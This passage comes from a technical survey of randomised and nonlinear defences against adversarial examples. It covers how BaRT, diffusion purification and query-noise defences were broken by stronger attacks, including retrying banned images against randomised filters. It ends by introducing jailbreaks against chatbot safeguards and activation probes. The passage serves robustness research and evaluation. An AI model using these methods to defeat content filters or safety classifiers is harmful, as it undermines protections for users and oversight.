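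Higher resolution doesn't always shrink the ℓ∞ guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture remains recognisable under stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If an image is four times as wide and high, σ can be about four times as large, and so can the certified radius, which keeps the ℓ∞ guarantee about the same. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were similarly no easier to attack.

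## Stronger randomised defences under stronger tests, 2019 to 2026

After 2018, a new random defence had to withstand EOT, an attack that averages gradients over the defence's random draws. Designers first added much more randomness, and later used generative models to clean the image before classifying it. Some designers reported robust accuracy far above that of adversarial training. Other researchers then attacked these defences with more accurate gradients, better loss functions and more steps, and most of the advantage disappeared.

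### A barrage of transformations

In 2019, Edward Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT. For each prediction, it picks several image transformations from a large collection and applies them in random order and at random strengths. One draw might crop the image, compress it as a JPEG and shift its colours, while the next might blur it and add noise. An attacker can allow for any one transformation, but the designers hoped that a small change to the image would not fool the classifier under so many combinations.

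*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that Raff and colleagues claimed BaRT had 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy must have been about 4% or less, and the ratio reflects that low baseline as much as BaRT's performance.

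Raff and colleagues tested BaRT with an attack adapted to its design. They used BPDA because some transformations have no useful gradient. For most of the transformations, they trained a small neural network to imitate each one, then sent the gradient back through that network. But they did this even for transformations whose exact gradients were available.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its designers could not release the code or weights. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and perturbations of up to 16/255. The table shows BaRT's accuracy for each type of gradient the attack used.

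| Gradient used by the attack | All 26 transformations | The 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Every transformation treated as if it did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The imitation networks gave a worse gradient than ignoring the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, but cropping a 224-by-224 photograph can move its contents much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered photographs, whereas during an attack they received images that earlier transformations had changed. Finally, the gradient passes through several imitation networks in a row, so one bad imitation can ruin it.

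An ordinary adversarially trained network kept 37.10% on Imagenette at the same budget, so BaRT was the less robust of the two.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked BaRT on CIFAR-10 without removing the transformations that have no gradient. They combined EOT with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. At a budget of 0.031, BaRT kept 3.4% accuracy with one transformation per image, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. Using ten transformations lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.4% to 92.5%. The 43.5% figure probably overstates BaRT's robustness, because another attack in the paper reduced the ten-transformation version to 23.2%. An adversarially trained network in the same experiments kept 52.0%.

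### Averaging the wrong quantity

BaRT's designers had not explained their choice of transformations, so a better choice might have made it robust. Sitawarin and colleagues looked for one by using an automated search to set how often and how strongly to apply each of 33 differentiable transformations. The resulting defence kept 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette against standard EOT with exact gradients, but only 6.34% against their own attack.

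Much of the difference comes from what each attack averages. The defence averages the network's outputs over n transformed copies of the image and then answers. Standard EOT computes a separate loss for each copy and averages the losses:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big).$$

Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the logits first, giving $F=\frac1n\sum_i f(t_i(x))$, and then maximised the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one:

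$$\max_{j\ne y}F_j-F_y.$$

In a two-class example, let s be the correct logit minus the wrong one. An attack that uses cross-entropy weights the gradient from each copy by $1/(1+e^{s})$. Suppose nine copies are right, with s = 4, and the tenth is wrong, with s = −10. The nine have weights of 0.018 each, while the tenth has a weight of almost 1, which is 86% of the total. A copy that the attack has already fooled therefore dominates the average in standard EOT, making an average over ten copies about as noisy as one over a single copy. With the logit gap, all ten copies count equally. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attacks with the lowest gradient variance were the strongest.

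The new attack had two more changes, a more elaborate form of momentum and extra weight on gradients that travel through a network's skip connections, which carry a signal around a block of layers. The defence's accuracy was 23% against the new momentum alone, 51% against the other two changes without momentum, and 6% against all three together. On CIFAR-10 the choice of attack mattered much less, with accuracy at 33.83% under standard EOT and 29.91% under the new attack.

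Even with adversarial training, the defence was less robust than adversarial training without random transformations. Its accuracy under attack was 8.68% on Imagenette and 41.30% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.10% and 45.30% without the transformations. The new attack needed more than a thousand steps to reach full strength on Imagenette, but Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 steps per attack during training.

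Tramèr and colleagues had found in 2020 that a poor choice of loss was a common problem. They broke thirteen published defences, and the designers of nearly all of them had already tried some kind of adaptive attack. Several of the thirteen used random draws at test time, including ME-Net, which hides randomly chosen pixels and reconstructs the image, and Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other images. Tramèr and colleagues found that the original tests of ME-Net and Mixup Inference failed to attack the whole system at once. The ME-Net tests also used an inconsistent loss, meaning one whose highest point need not be a successful attack. Averaging over more draws can't repair such a loss, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The average loss that missed attacks on Pinot and colleagues' mixtures was also inconsistent.

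Rathbun and colleagues also mixed whole defences, including BaRT, by choosing among them at random, and reported a 37.3% increase in robustness on CIFAR-10 over any single defence they tested. Adversarial examples made for one defence fooled another only 21.62% of the time on average. But their attack on several defences at once follows a weighted sum of the gradients, and Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that such attacks can miss changes to an input that fool most of a mixture, so the true increase may be smaller.

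### Enough randomness or enough accuracy

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that many defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD, which does not average over random draws. They also pointed out that a random transformation hinders an attacker only if the network responds differently to different draws, but those differences also cause mistakes on ordinary images. Designers therefore train the network to tolerate the transformations, which reduces the protection the randomness provides.

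The striped images illustrate the conflict. Suppose a defender brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount t, drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05, before the pixel-summing classifier sees it. An unattacked vertical image then scores 16(0.01 + t), which is positive for 60% of draws. If an attacker darkens every pixel by 0.02, the score is positive for 40% of draws. The random shift therefore raises robust accuracy from 0% to 40% but lowers accuracy without an attack from 100% to 60%.

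A majority vote over many draws restores the ordinary accuracy to 100%, because most draws are right, but returns the robust accuracy to 0%, because most draws are wrong under attack. The defender could instead train on randomly brightened images until the classifier is right on every draw. Total brightness no longer separates the classes in these images, so a successful classifier would have to use the direction of the stripe, as the stripe detector does. The stripe detector labels the image correctly for every value of t, with or without the attacker's change. It is just as reliable if the defender stops changing the brightness at test time, so the random brightness is useful here only as training data.

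In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) used hardware noise only during training. They lowered a graphics processor's voltage while it trained small image networks, which caused tiny random errors in the arithmetic. They then ran the finished networks at normal voltage, where their answers are deterministic. Training this way used 34% to 39% less power, and the networks were more accurate under PGD than those trained at normal voltage, with or without adversarial training. The gain was smaller for the largest network, and PGD was the only attack they tried, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

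### Adding noise and taking it away

Purification may avoid the conflict Gao and colleagues described. The defender adds enough noise to disrupt the attacker's change, then uses a generative model to restore a clear image. An ordinary classifier can label the restored image without being trained to tolerate the noise.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) used an energy-based model, which learns a function U that is low for images like those in its training data and high for others. Starting from the input, the defence repeats the Langevin update

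$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\tau z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise and τ sets the step size. The second term moves the image towards lower energy, and the third moves it at random. Over many steps the image should lose the attacker's pattern and still show the same object. The classifier then averages its logits over several purified copies. With a classifier that had no adversarial training, the defence reached a robust accuracy of about 55% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

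Defences using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in small steps, soon produced higher robust accuracy figures. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds enough Gaussian noise to the input to obscure the attacker's change, but not enough to destroy the object, and then runs the model's denoising steps to remove the noise. They reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack adapted to random classifiers.

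The evaluation again depended on how the gradient was computed. Denoising runs the diffusion model many times in sequence, and storing every intermediate result for an exact gradient takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues recomputed those results approximately. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed the full gradient for a version with fewer denoising steps, then applied the resulting input changes to the real defence. Using PGD with EOT, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about half. They also proposed an improved purifier, which kept 70.47% accuracy under AutoAttack but only about 56% under their PGD attack. The AutoAttack figures for these defences were therefore well above their true robust accuracy.

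In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the remaining protection came from the denoising or from the random draw. They gave the attacker the random numbers the defence would use. If the denoising removed adversarial changes, this knowledge should have made little difference. Robust accuracy fell sharply, and they concluded that purification depends mainly on its randomness and has limited ability to remove adversarial changes.

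Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole defence can make the diffusion model itself produce an image the classifier gets wrong. When they corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and let the attacker submit the same image more than once, the defence collapsed. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some of the lost robustness, but they found another attack that defeated the vote too.

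These results suggest that purification protects a classifier mostly when the attacker gets one attempt against one unknown random draw. This is much less protection than one would expect from the early figures, but more than an undefended network has.

### How to test a random defence

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients in 2018:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
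2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these signs should appear if the gradient attack works well. An attacker with many steps could stop after one, and a white-box attacker could ignore the gradient and use the black-box method. An attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace it with a picture of something else. But a defence that shows none of these signs may still fail against an attack with a better loss function.

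Randomised defences need further checks. A tester should increase the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling, then do the same with the number of steps. Ten draws and 100 steps may be enough for one defence but far too few for another, as the thousand-step attack on random transformations showed. The tester should also include an attack that uses no gradients, and average several outputs for each altered image to avoid mistaking a lucky draw for progress.

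Results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. If an altered image fools 30% of the defence's random draws, the attack succeeds 97% of the time under a test that counts any error in ten draws, but almost never under one that requires all ten to be wrong. Sitawarin and colleagues make each adversarial example once, then report mean accuracy over ten fresh runs of the defence. *Stochastic Security* treats the average over all draws as the classifier to beat, and requires the attacker to use enough draws to estimate that average accurately before claiming success. Either rule is defensible, but readers can compare results only if testers state which rule they used.

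A standard attack can make a randomised defence look far more robust than it is. Most of the attacks in AutoAttack stop at the first misclassification, which makes sense for a deterministic classifier. With a random one, they may stop at an image that was misclassified on only one random draw. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack's mode for random classifiers, with 20 draws per gradient, against their tuned defence on Imagenette. Accuracy was 88.62%, compared with 89.04% under no attack and 6.34% under their own attack.

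### Oscillating units, 2026

That last result is directly relevant to one of the highest recent claims of robust accuracy. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack's random mode and 20 draws. All the results for this defence come from their own tests.

Habibi and colleagues' network replaces ordinary units with small oscillators. Each oscillator is a vector of length one that rotates in response to the image and to its neighbours. The vectors start in random directions and update three times in each of three blocks. Habibi and colleagues suggest that if an attack disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back into agreement. They first train the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then train it to classify. They use no adversarial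 examples, and they estimate that training takes 358 times less computation than it does for one of the leading adversarially trained models.

Habibi and colleagues ran more checks on their defence than many designers do. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100, as it should when the attacker takes more steps. An attack that uses only the network's scores left accuracy at 81.81%. They point out that this is also as it should be, since a white-box attack such as PGD ought to do better than a score-only one.

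But adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50, with no knowledge of the oscillators, left accuracy at only 70.59%, which is the second warning sign. A white-box attacker could have used the same examples, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, about six points below the headline figure. It is probably lower, because an attacker could choose whichever method works for each image. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy further.

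The random starting directions seem to contribute nothing. A version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%. That version is deterministic, so the full AutoAttack would apply to it, but the paper reports only the result from the random mode.

The defence is also very sensitive to its settings. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised accuracy on unaltered images to 92.06% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Two training runs with the same listed settings reached 75.85% and 30.13%. Habibi and colleagues take the effect of dimension as a sign that robustness depends on a narrow range of dynamics. Another possible explanation is that the two-dimensional version gives the attack a poor gradient. An attack on the averaged logits, with momentum and at least a thousand steps, would help distinguish these explanations. Larger perturbation budgets would also help, since all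 their ℓ∞ tests used 8/255.

### Averaging over shifted copies, 2025

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a more modest claim for a defence that anyone can add to a trained network. It shifts the image by up to d pixels in each direction, computes the network's internal features for every shifted copy, realigns the features and averages them. With d = 3 there are 49 copies. The defence is named after stochastic resonance, a signal-processing technique that adds noise to recover detail lost to rounding. The shifts could be random, but Lao and colleagues use every shift in the range, so the classifier they tested is deterministic.

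The table gives their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, which are FGSM, two versions of PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Defence and attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 45.90% |
| With shifted copies, attacker unaware of them | 53.68% |
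| With shifted copies, attacker uses gradients from every copy | 50.95% |

About two thirds of the gain remained against the informed attacker, which is plausible because the defence adds a little averaging to a network that was already robust. But Lao and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for the unaware attacker, and nobody else appears to have tested the defence.

The largest gains are on networks with no other protection. On one such network, the shifts raised accuracy under PGD from 0.03% to 65.38%. Lao and colleagues don't label this test as adaptive, and the gain resembles the early results for random resizing, which vanished once the attacker accounted for the resizing.

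They explain the defence by supposing that the attacker's change affects each shifted copy differently, so that the effects partly cancel. If the effects on N copies were unrelated, averaging would shrink their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt N$, or 7 for 49 copies. But when they attacked an ImageNet network through all the copies, the effects in its last block had an average correlation of 0.36. For effects of equal size with correlation ρ, the average is smaller by a factor of

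$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}},$$

which is 0.61 here, whereas unrelated effects would give 0.14. More copies would hardly help, since the factor can't fall below $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 0.6. As with mixtures of classifiers, the part of the attack that works on every copy sets the limit.

Lao and colleagues also count the memory an adaptive attack needs as an advantage of the defence. On one ImageNet-sized image, memory use rose from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes. An attacker can avoid most of this increase by processing the copies one at a time. A first pass finds the average features and the loss, and a second pass recomputes each copy and adds its share of the gradient. This takes more time but little more memory than attacking a single copy.

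### The benchmark in 2026

RobustBench, the usual leaderboard for robust image classifiers, scores entries with the full, deterministic version of AutoAttack. Habibi and colleagues give its two highest CIFAR-10 results, at 8/255, as 75.28% and 73.71%. These are the best figures in 2026 from a common test that the defences' designers did not choose. They are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, because AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence.

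Neither model uses randomness. The 73.71% model, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, was adversarially trained on about 300 million different images, most of them synthetic. The 75.28% entry, MeanSparse, starts from an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that sets an internal activation to its average value whenever the two are close. This is a nonlinear step with a flat region, much like the saturated units of 2017. It adds less than two points to the network's robustness, nearly all of which comes from adversarial training.

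Random classifiers are missing from the RobustBench leaderboard partly because it accepts only models that always give the same output for the same image. It also excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero and models that run an optimisation for each prediction. Its designers adopted these restrictions because a fixed set of attacks can't evaluate such models reliably. AutoAttack's result on one defence supports their decision, since it measured 88.62% robust accuracy when the true figure was at most 6.34%. The rankings therefore can't show whether a random classifier could match the leaders. None of the random defences described here has kept 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget once outside researchers designed an attack for it.

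## Randomness against attackers who can only query, 2021 to 2026

In the tests that broke most random defences, the attacker had the network's weights. Someone attacking a commercial image service usually sees only its outputs, and has to send many slightly different images and compare what comes back. A little randomness in each output can make those comparisons unreliable, so since 2021 several groups have proposed noise as a defence against this weaker attacker. The noise slows the attacker down, but some kinds also help an attacker who needs only one wrong output and can keep trying.

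### How an attack works without gradients

If the service returns a score for each label, the attacker can follow the margin f(x), which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. One approach is to add a small random change μu to the image and compute

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

The average of this quantity over many random directions u approximates the gradient, and the attacker can then proceed much as in PGD. A common version is natural evolution strategies (NES). Another approach is random search. The Square attack recolours a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the margin falls. SignHunter searches only for the sign of each pixel's change.

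Attackers who can only query a classifier need few queries to fool it. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the Square attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image tested, after 115 queries on average.

If the service returns only a label, the attacker picks a direction and uses binary search to find how far the image must move before the label changes. The attacker then tries other directions at that distance and keeps any that change the label sooner. This can take thousands of queries per image.

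### Why small noise upsets the comparison

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that query attacks rely on the assumption that each answer is for the exact image submitted. A defender can break that assumption by adding faint noise to the image before classifying it.

Suppose a trial change would lower the margin by 0.01, and the defender's noise makes each answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the attacker sees the margin rise instead of fall 44% of the time, and choosing by comparing answers is only slightly better than tossing a coin. An ordinary user whose image has a margin of 0.5 would hardly ever get a different label.

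Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that the effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's trial change. (Zeyu Qin led this work, and Chongli Qin led the earlier work on local linearity.) If the margin is close to linear near the image, and the defender's noise has standard deviation ν per pixel, the chance of seeing the wrong sign is

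$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{\mu}\right).$$

The slope cancels because it scales the noise and the trial change equally. With noise of ν = 0.02, the attacker gets the sign wrong 49% of the time for a trial change of μ = 0.001, 30% for μ = 0.02 and 16% for μ = 0.05.

An attacker can therefore respond by making larger trial changes. When both ν and μ were 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10, and Qin and colleagues say that earlier work overestimated the effect of small noise by ignoring this response. But larger trial changes give a less accurate estimate of the slope at the image. On ImageNet, increasing μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

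Noise also affects label-only attacks because their binary search repeatedly queries images near the decision boundary, where a small disturbance is most likely to change the label.

### Four places to put the randomness

Qin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the image. They allowed the attacker up to 10,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, and let it tune μ and average up to ten answers. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.02 raised the Bandit attack's failure rate from 3% to 47.8%. The NES attack still failed only 5% of the time, and an attacker can choose the method that works. Noise helped an adversarially trained network more. Across the seven attacks they tried, the lowest failure rate was 47.6% with adversarial training alone and 73.0% when noise of 0.05 was added. That noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.48% to 87.40%.

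*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise to the network's internal features instead. In the formula above, this multiplies ν/μ by the ratio of the margin's slope with respect to the features to its slope with respect to the pixels. Noise in a layer where this ratio is high confuses the attacker more. It also causes more mistakes on images with small margins, so the best layer is one where the images most sensitive to the noise have large margins. On a CIFAR-10 VGG19 network, noise in the deeper layers gave a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than noise on the image. Accuracy on unaltered images was 94.9% in both cases, but 58.4% of images survived 10,000 queries of the Square attack with feature noise, compared with 27.1% with input noise. The difference was much smaller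 on most other networks.

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, randomize the computation inside a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and shares information between them. They shuffle the position labels of a few patches, drop some patches, or drop some of the numbers that determine how much one patch attends to another. On ImageNet, the Square attack failed on 92.6% of images with shuffling and 90.6% with dropped patches, with almost no loss of accuracy on unattacked images.

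However, the high figures come largely from a short attack, because the Square attack ran for only 100 steps. The random resizing and padding of 2017 reached 89.5% in the same test, although a white-box attacker who averages over the resizing can reduce its accuracy to zero.

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits of an unmodified network by a random positive number, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. This preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label and ordinary accuracy don't change. But the confidence scores become misleading. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% for the narrower range and 4.5% for the wider one. This matters in medicine, for instance, where a doctor may act only on confident predictions.

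The table gives accuracy before and after adding the defence for all four papers. The networks and attack settings differ, and only the input-noise test includes averaging, so the rows do not rank the defences.

| Randomness | Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Images surviving the Square attack | Limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 96.60% → 93.60% | 2% → 11.6% | 10,000 queries |
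| Input noise | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.90% → 73.00% | 0% → 10.1% | 10,000 queries |
| Feature noise | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 96.28% → 94.93% | 0.1% → 58.4% | 10,000 queries |
| Random attention | ViT-small, ImageNet | 81.40% → 80.98% | 1.2% → 95.4% | 100 steps |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | No change | 0% → 57% | 10,000 queries |

### Averaging within a query budget

An obvious way for an attacker to try to counter randomness is to submit the same image several times. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a simple version, in which the attacker repeats each probe and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

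An attacker who sees scores can average M answers for each image, as a white-box attacker averages gradients. This reduces the noise by a factor of √M, but each step takes M times as many queries. In the earlier example, averaging ten answers reduces the chance of a wrong comparison from 44% to 33%, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 8%. But with a limit of 10,000 queries, an attacker who averages a hundred answers can test only about a hundred images.

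Nguyen and colleagues' results show when this exchange is worthwhile. The table gives the robust accuracy of their VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 queries in every case.

| Attack | Input noise, no averaging | Input noise, M = 10 | Feature noise, no averaging | Feature noise, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 27.1% | 3.2% | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% | 7.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% |
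| NES | 58.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Averaging made Square and SignHunter much stronger without extra queries. It made NES weaker, probably because NES already averages over many random directions, each with fresh noise. Repeating a query in the same direction reduces the noise no more than trying a new direction does, and it reveals less about the gradient.

An attacker with a smaller query budget has less room to repeat queries. With 1,000 queries against input noise on the same network, SignHunter left 22.7% of images correctly classified without averaging, 15.9% when it averaged five answers per image, and 23.3% when it averaged ten, because averaging ten left too few steps for the attack.

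The noise helps much less if an attacker who averages M queries per step is allowed M times as many queries, and so can take the same number of steps. On a ResNet-50 with feature noise, robust accuracy against the Square attack was 54.5% with 1,000 queries and no averaging. Averaging ten queries per step reduced it to 37.3% with the same 1,000 queries and to 21.1% with 10,000.

Averaging had a large effect in Qin and colleagues' experiments. At a fixed 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers reduced the Square attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. They argue from a theorem that the effect is limited, because their upper bound on the attacker's error stays above zero however many answers the attacker averages. But an upper bound doesn't show that the error is that large. With unlimited averaging, the attacker sees the network's mean score exactly and faces the same kind of problem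 as with an undefended network.

Gu and colleagues argue that averaging answers would fail against their transformers because the networks are highly nonlinear and because it takes too many queries, but they report no test of this. Nonlinearity is a weak reason, since the average of enough answers approaches the network's mean output however irregular the individual answers are. The number of queries is a better reason if the service limits it.

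### Averaging against scaled logits

Logit scaling looks more resistant at first. With 1,000 queries and no averaging, the Square attack succeeded on 40.5% of images for the narrower range of m and 36.3% for the wider one. Averaging ten answers, with 10,000 queries in total, raised these figures only to 55.5% and 42.5%. Without averaging, more queries hardly helped. In another test, the success rate for the wider range stayed at 44.5% with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues take such results to suggest "genuine robustness".

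Longer averages contradict that interpretation. The next table shows the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under the paper's general limit of 10,000 queries.

| Defence | No averaging | M = 25 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 56.41% | 62.45% | 74.07% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 46.17% | 75.73% | 73.24% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 86.39% | 96.97% | 83.69% |
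| Feature noise | 68.95% | 84.89% | 83.85% |

The figures without averaging come from a separate test. Success rates for logit scaling at 1,000 queries differ by up to 11 points between two of the paper's tests, so small differences mean little. But for the wider range, averaging 25 answers raised the success rate by almost 30 points. The attack without averaging had apparently stalled. If it stores the lowest margin found so far, one unusually small m can produce a misleadingly low value that later images can't get below, so further queries are wasted.

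An attacker may be able to cancel the randomness without averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the logits all multiplied by the same m. If the true logits are 6, 3 and 1, the service might return 12, 6 and 2, or 30, 15 and 5. In every case, the gap between the top two is 0.6 times the gap between the first and third. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the label is about to change, and the attacker can compute it without noise from a single answer. If the service returns probabilities, the differences between their logarithms give the same ratio, unless rounding has turned some of the probabilities into zeros. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but not this attack, so their results probably overstate the protection against someone who knows how the defence works.

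They acknowledge that logit scaling does little against label-only attacks, since the labels are correct. Input and feature noise work better against these attacks. On the CIFAR-10 VGG19 network, input noise raised robust accuracy against the label-only attack SignFlip from 6.4% to 86.0%, and feature noise raised it to 76.5%.

### The attacker who simply tries again

The attacks described so far use the classifier's answers to improve an image. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a randomized filter may already have an image that works occasionally, and needs only to keep submitting it. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is $1-0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. Resubmitting doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same image the same answer every time.

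If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability $p^N$, so an attacker who keeps submitting the same image becomes more likely to get a wrong label. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Fixing the random numbers in advance keeps the probability at p, however many times the attacker submits the image.

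They tested this with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the answers into votes. They then compared using fresh noise for every vote with reusing the same noise patterns. As the number of attempts grew, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with reused noise, even with the 100 copies per vote that the designers of smoothing had used.

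Voting over more draws reduces the problem. If 60% of draws are right, a vote over 101 of them is wrong about 2% of the time, so an attacker has an even chance of success after about 35 attempts. With 1,001 draws, the chance of a wrong vote is negligible. But a vote that large also removes nearly all the noise from the answers a searching attacker receives, so the defender loses the protection the noise was meant to provide.

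The nag factor applies to input noise, feature noise and random choices inside a transformer because they can change the label, but not to logit scaling, which never does. Published success rates may not reflect the nag factor. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, define an adversarial example as an image for which the network's average output is wrong, which excludes images that succeed only on some random draws.

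Lucas and colleagues also measured how much robustness defences lose when their random numbers are fixed, this time against a white-box attacker. Smoothing lost almost nothing once each vote used about five noisy copies. The robustness of DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but only to 83% when it alternated between two. The researchers conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. However, later work showed that their attack was too weak for DiffPure, so these figures don't settle how much the randomness contributes.

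Their complaint that randomness hinders evaluators is easier to accept. Testers often run a query-based attack to check whether a defence is merely hiding its gradient, and noise weakens that attack for testers as well as for real attackers. If the model is deterministic, a tester can also search a grid of nearby images directly. On a network with the winner-takes-all layers of 2019, a grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also publish a deterministic version for testing.

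### What the service has to limit

Noise helps most when the service strictly limits queries. Against Nguyen and colleagues' ResNet-50 with feature noise, the strongest attack left 17.3% robust accuracy after 1,000 queries and 11.3% after 10,000. These figures assume the attacker can choose between Square and SignHunter and average up to ten answers. Without the defence, Square left 0.8% after 1,000 queries. The limit also needs to cover all of an attacker's accounts together, since ten accounts with 1,000 queries each allow 10,000 queries.

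Limiting queries does little against an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and submits it once. This attacker doesn't compare responses to different queries, so the noise has no comparisons to disrupt. Qin and colleagues exclude these transfer attacks from their study because the attacks usually assume a substitute trained on the target's training data, which real attackers can seldom get.

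Retries need a separate and much lower limit. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. A service that blocks an account after a few suspicious images could tolerate this risk better than one that lets people upload the same file repeatedly.

Fixing the random draw for each user would stop both averaging and retries within one account. But that user would then face a deterministic model, and could compare nearby images as reliably as if there were no randomness. Fixing the draw for each image is more promising. The service could compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that an identical image always gets the same answer and a slightly different one gets unrelated noise.

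The attacker could still change one pixel by one brightness level to get a fresh random draw, and could average the results from a set of almost identical images or use them to retry. To prevent this, the service would have to recognise near-duplicates. Qin and colleagues mention systems that compare each query with earlier ones, and warn that these systems need a lot of storage and computation if an attacker spreads the queries over a long period. A service that could reliably recognise near-duplicates could also refuse them, and would then need the noise less.

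## Nonlinear and randomised safeguards for language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers returned to both ideas once language models came into wide use. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with tasks such as building weapons or breaking into computers, but users can often get answers anyway with carefully worded prompts, called jailbreaks. Developers therefore add classifiers that screen prompts and responses. Some researchers have made these classifiers more nonlinear, and others have made random changes to the prompt before the model processes it.

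### Probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind averages one layer's activations over all the tokens to get a vector z, then computes a linear score:

$$s=w_0+w^\top z.$$

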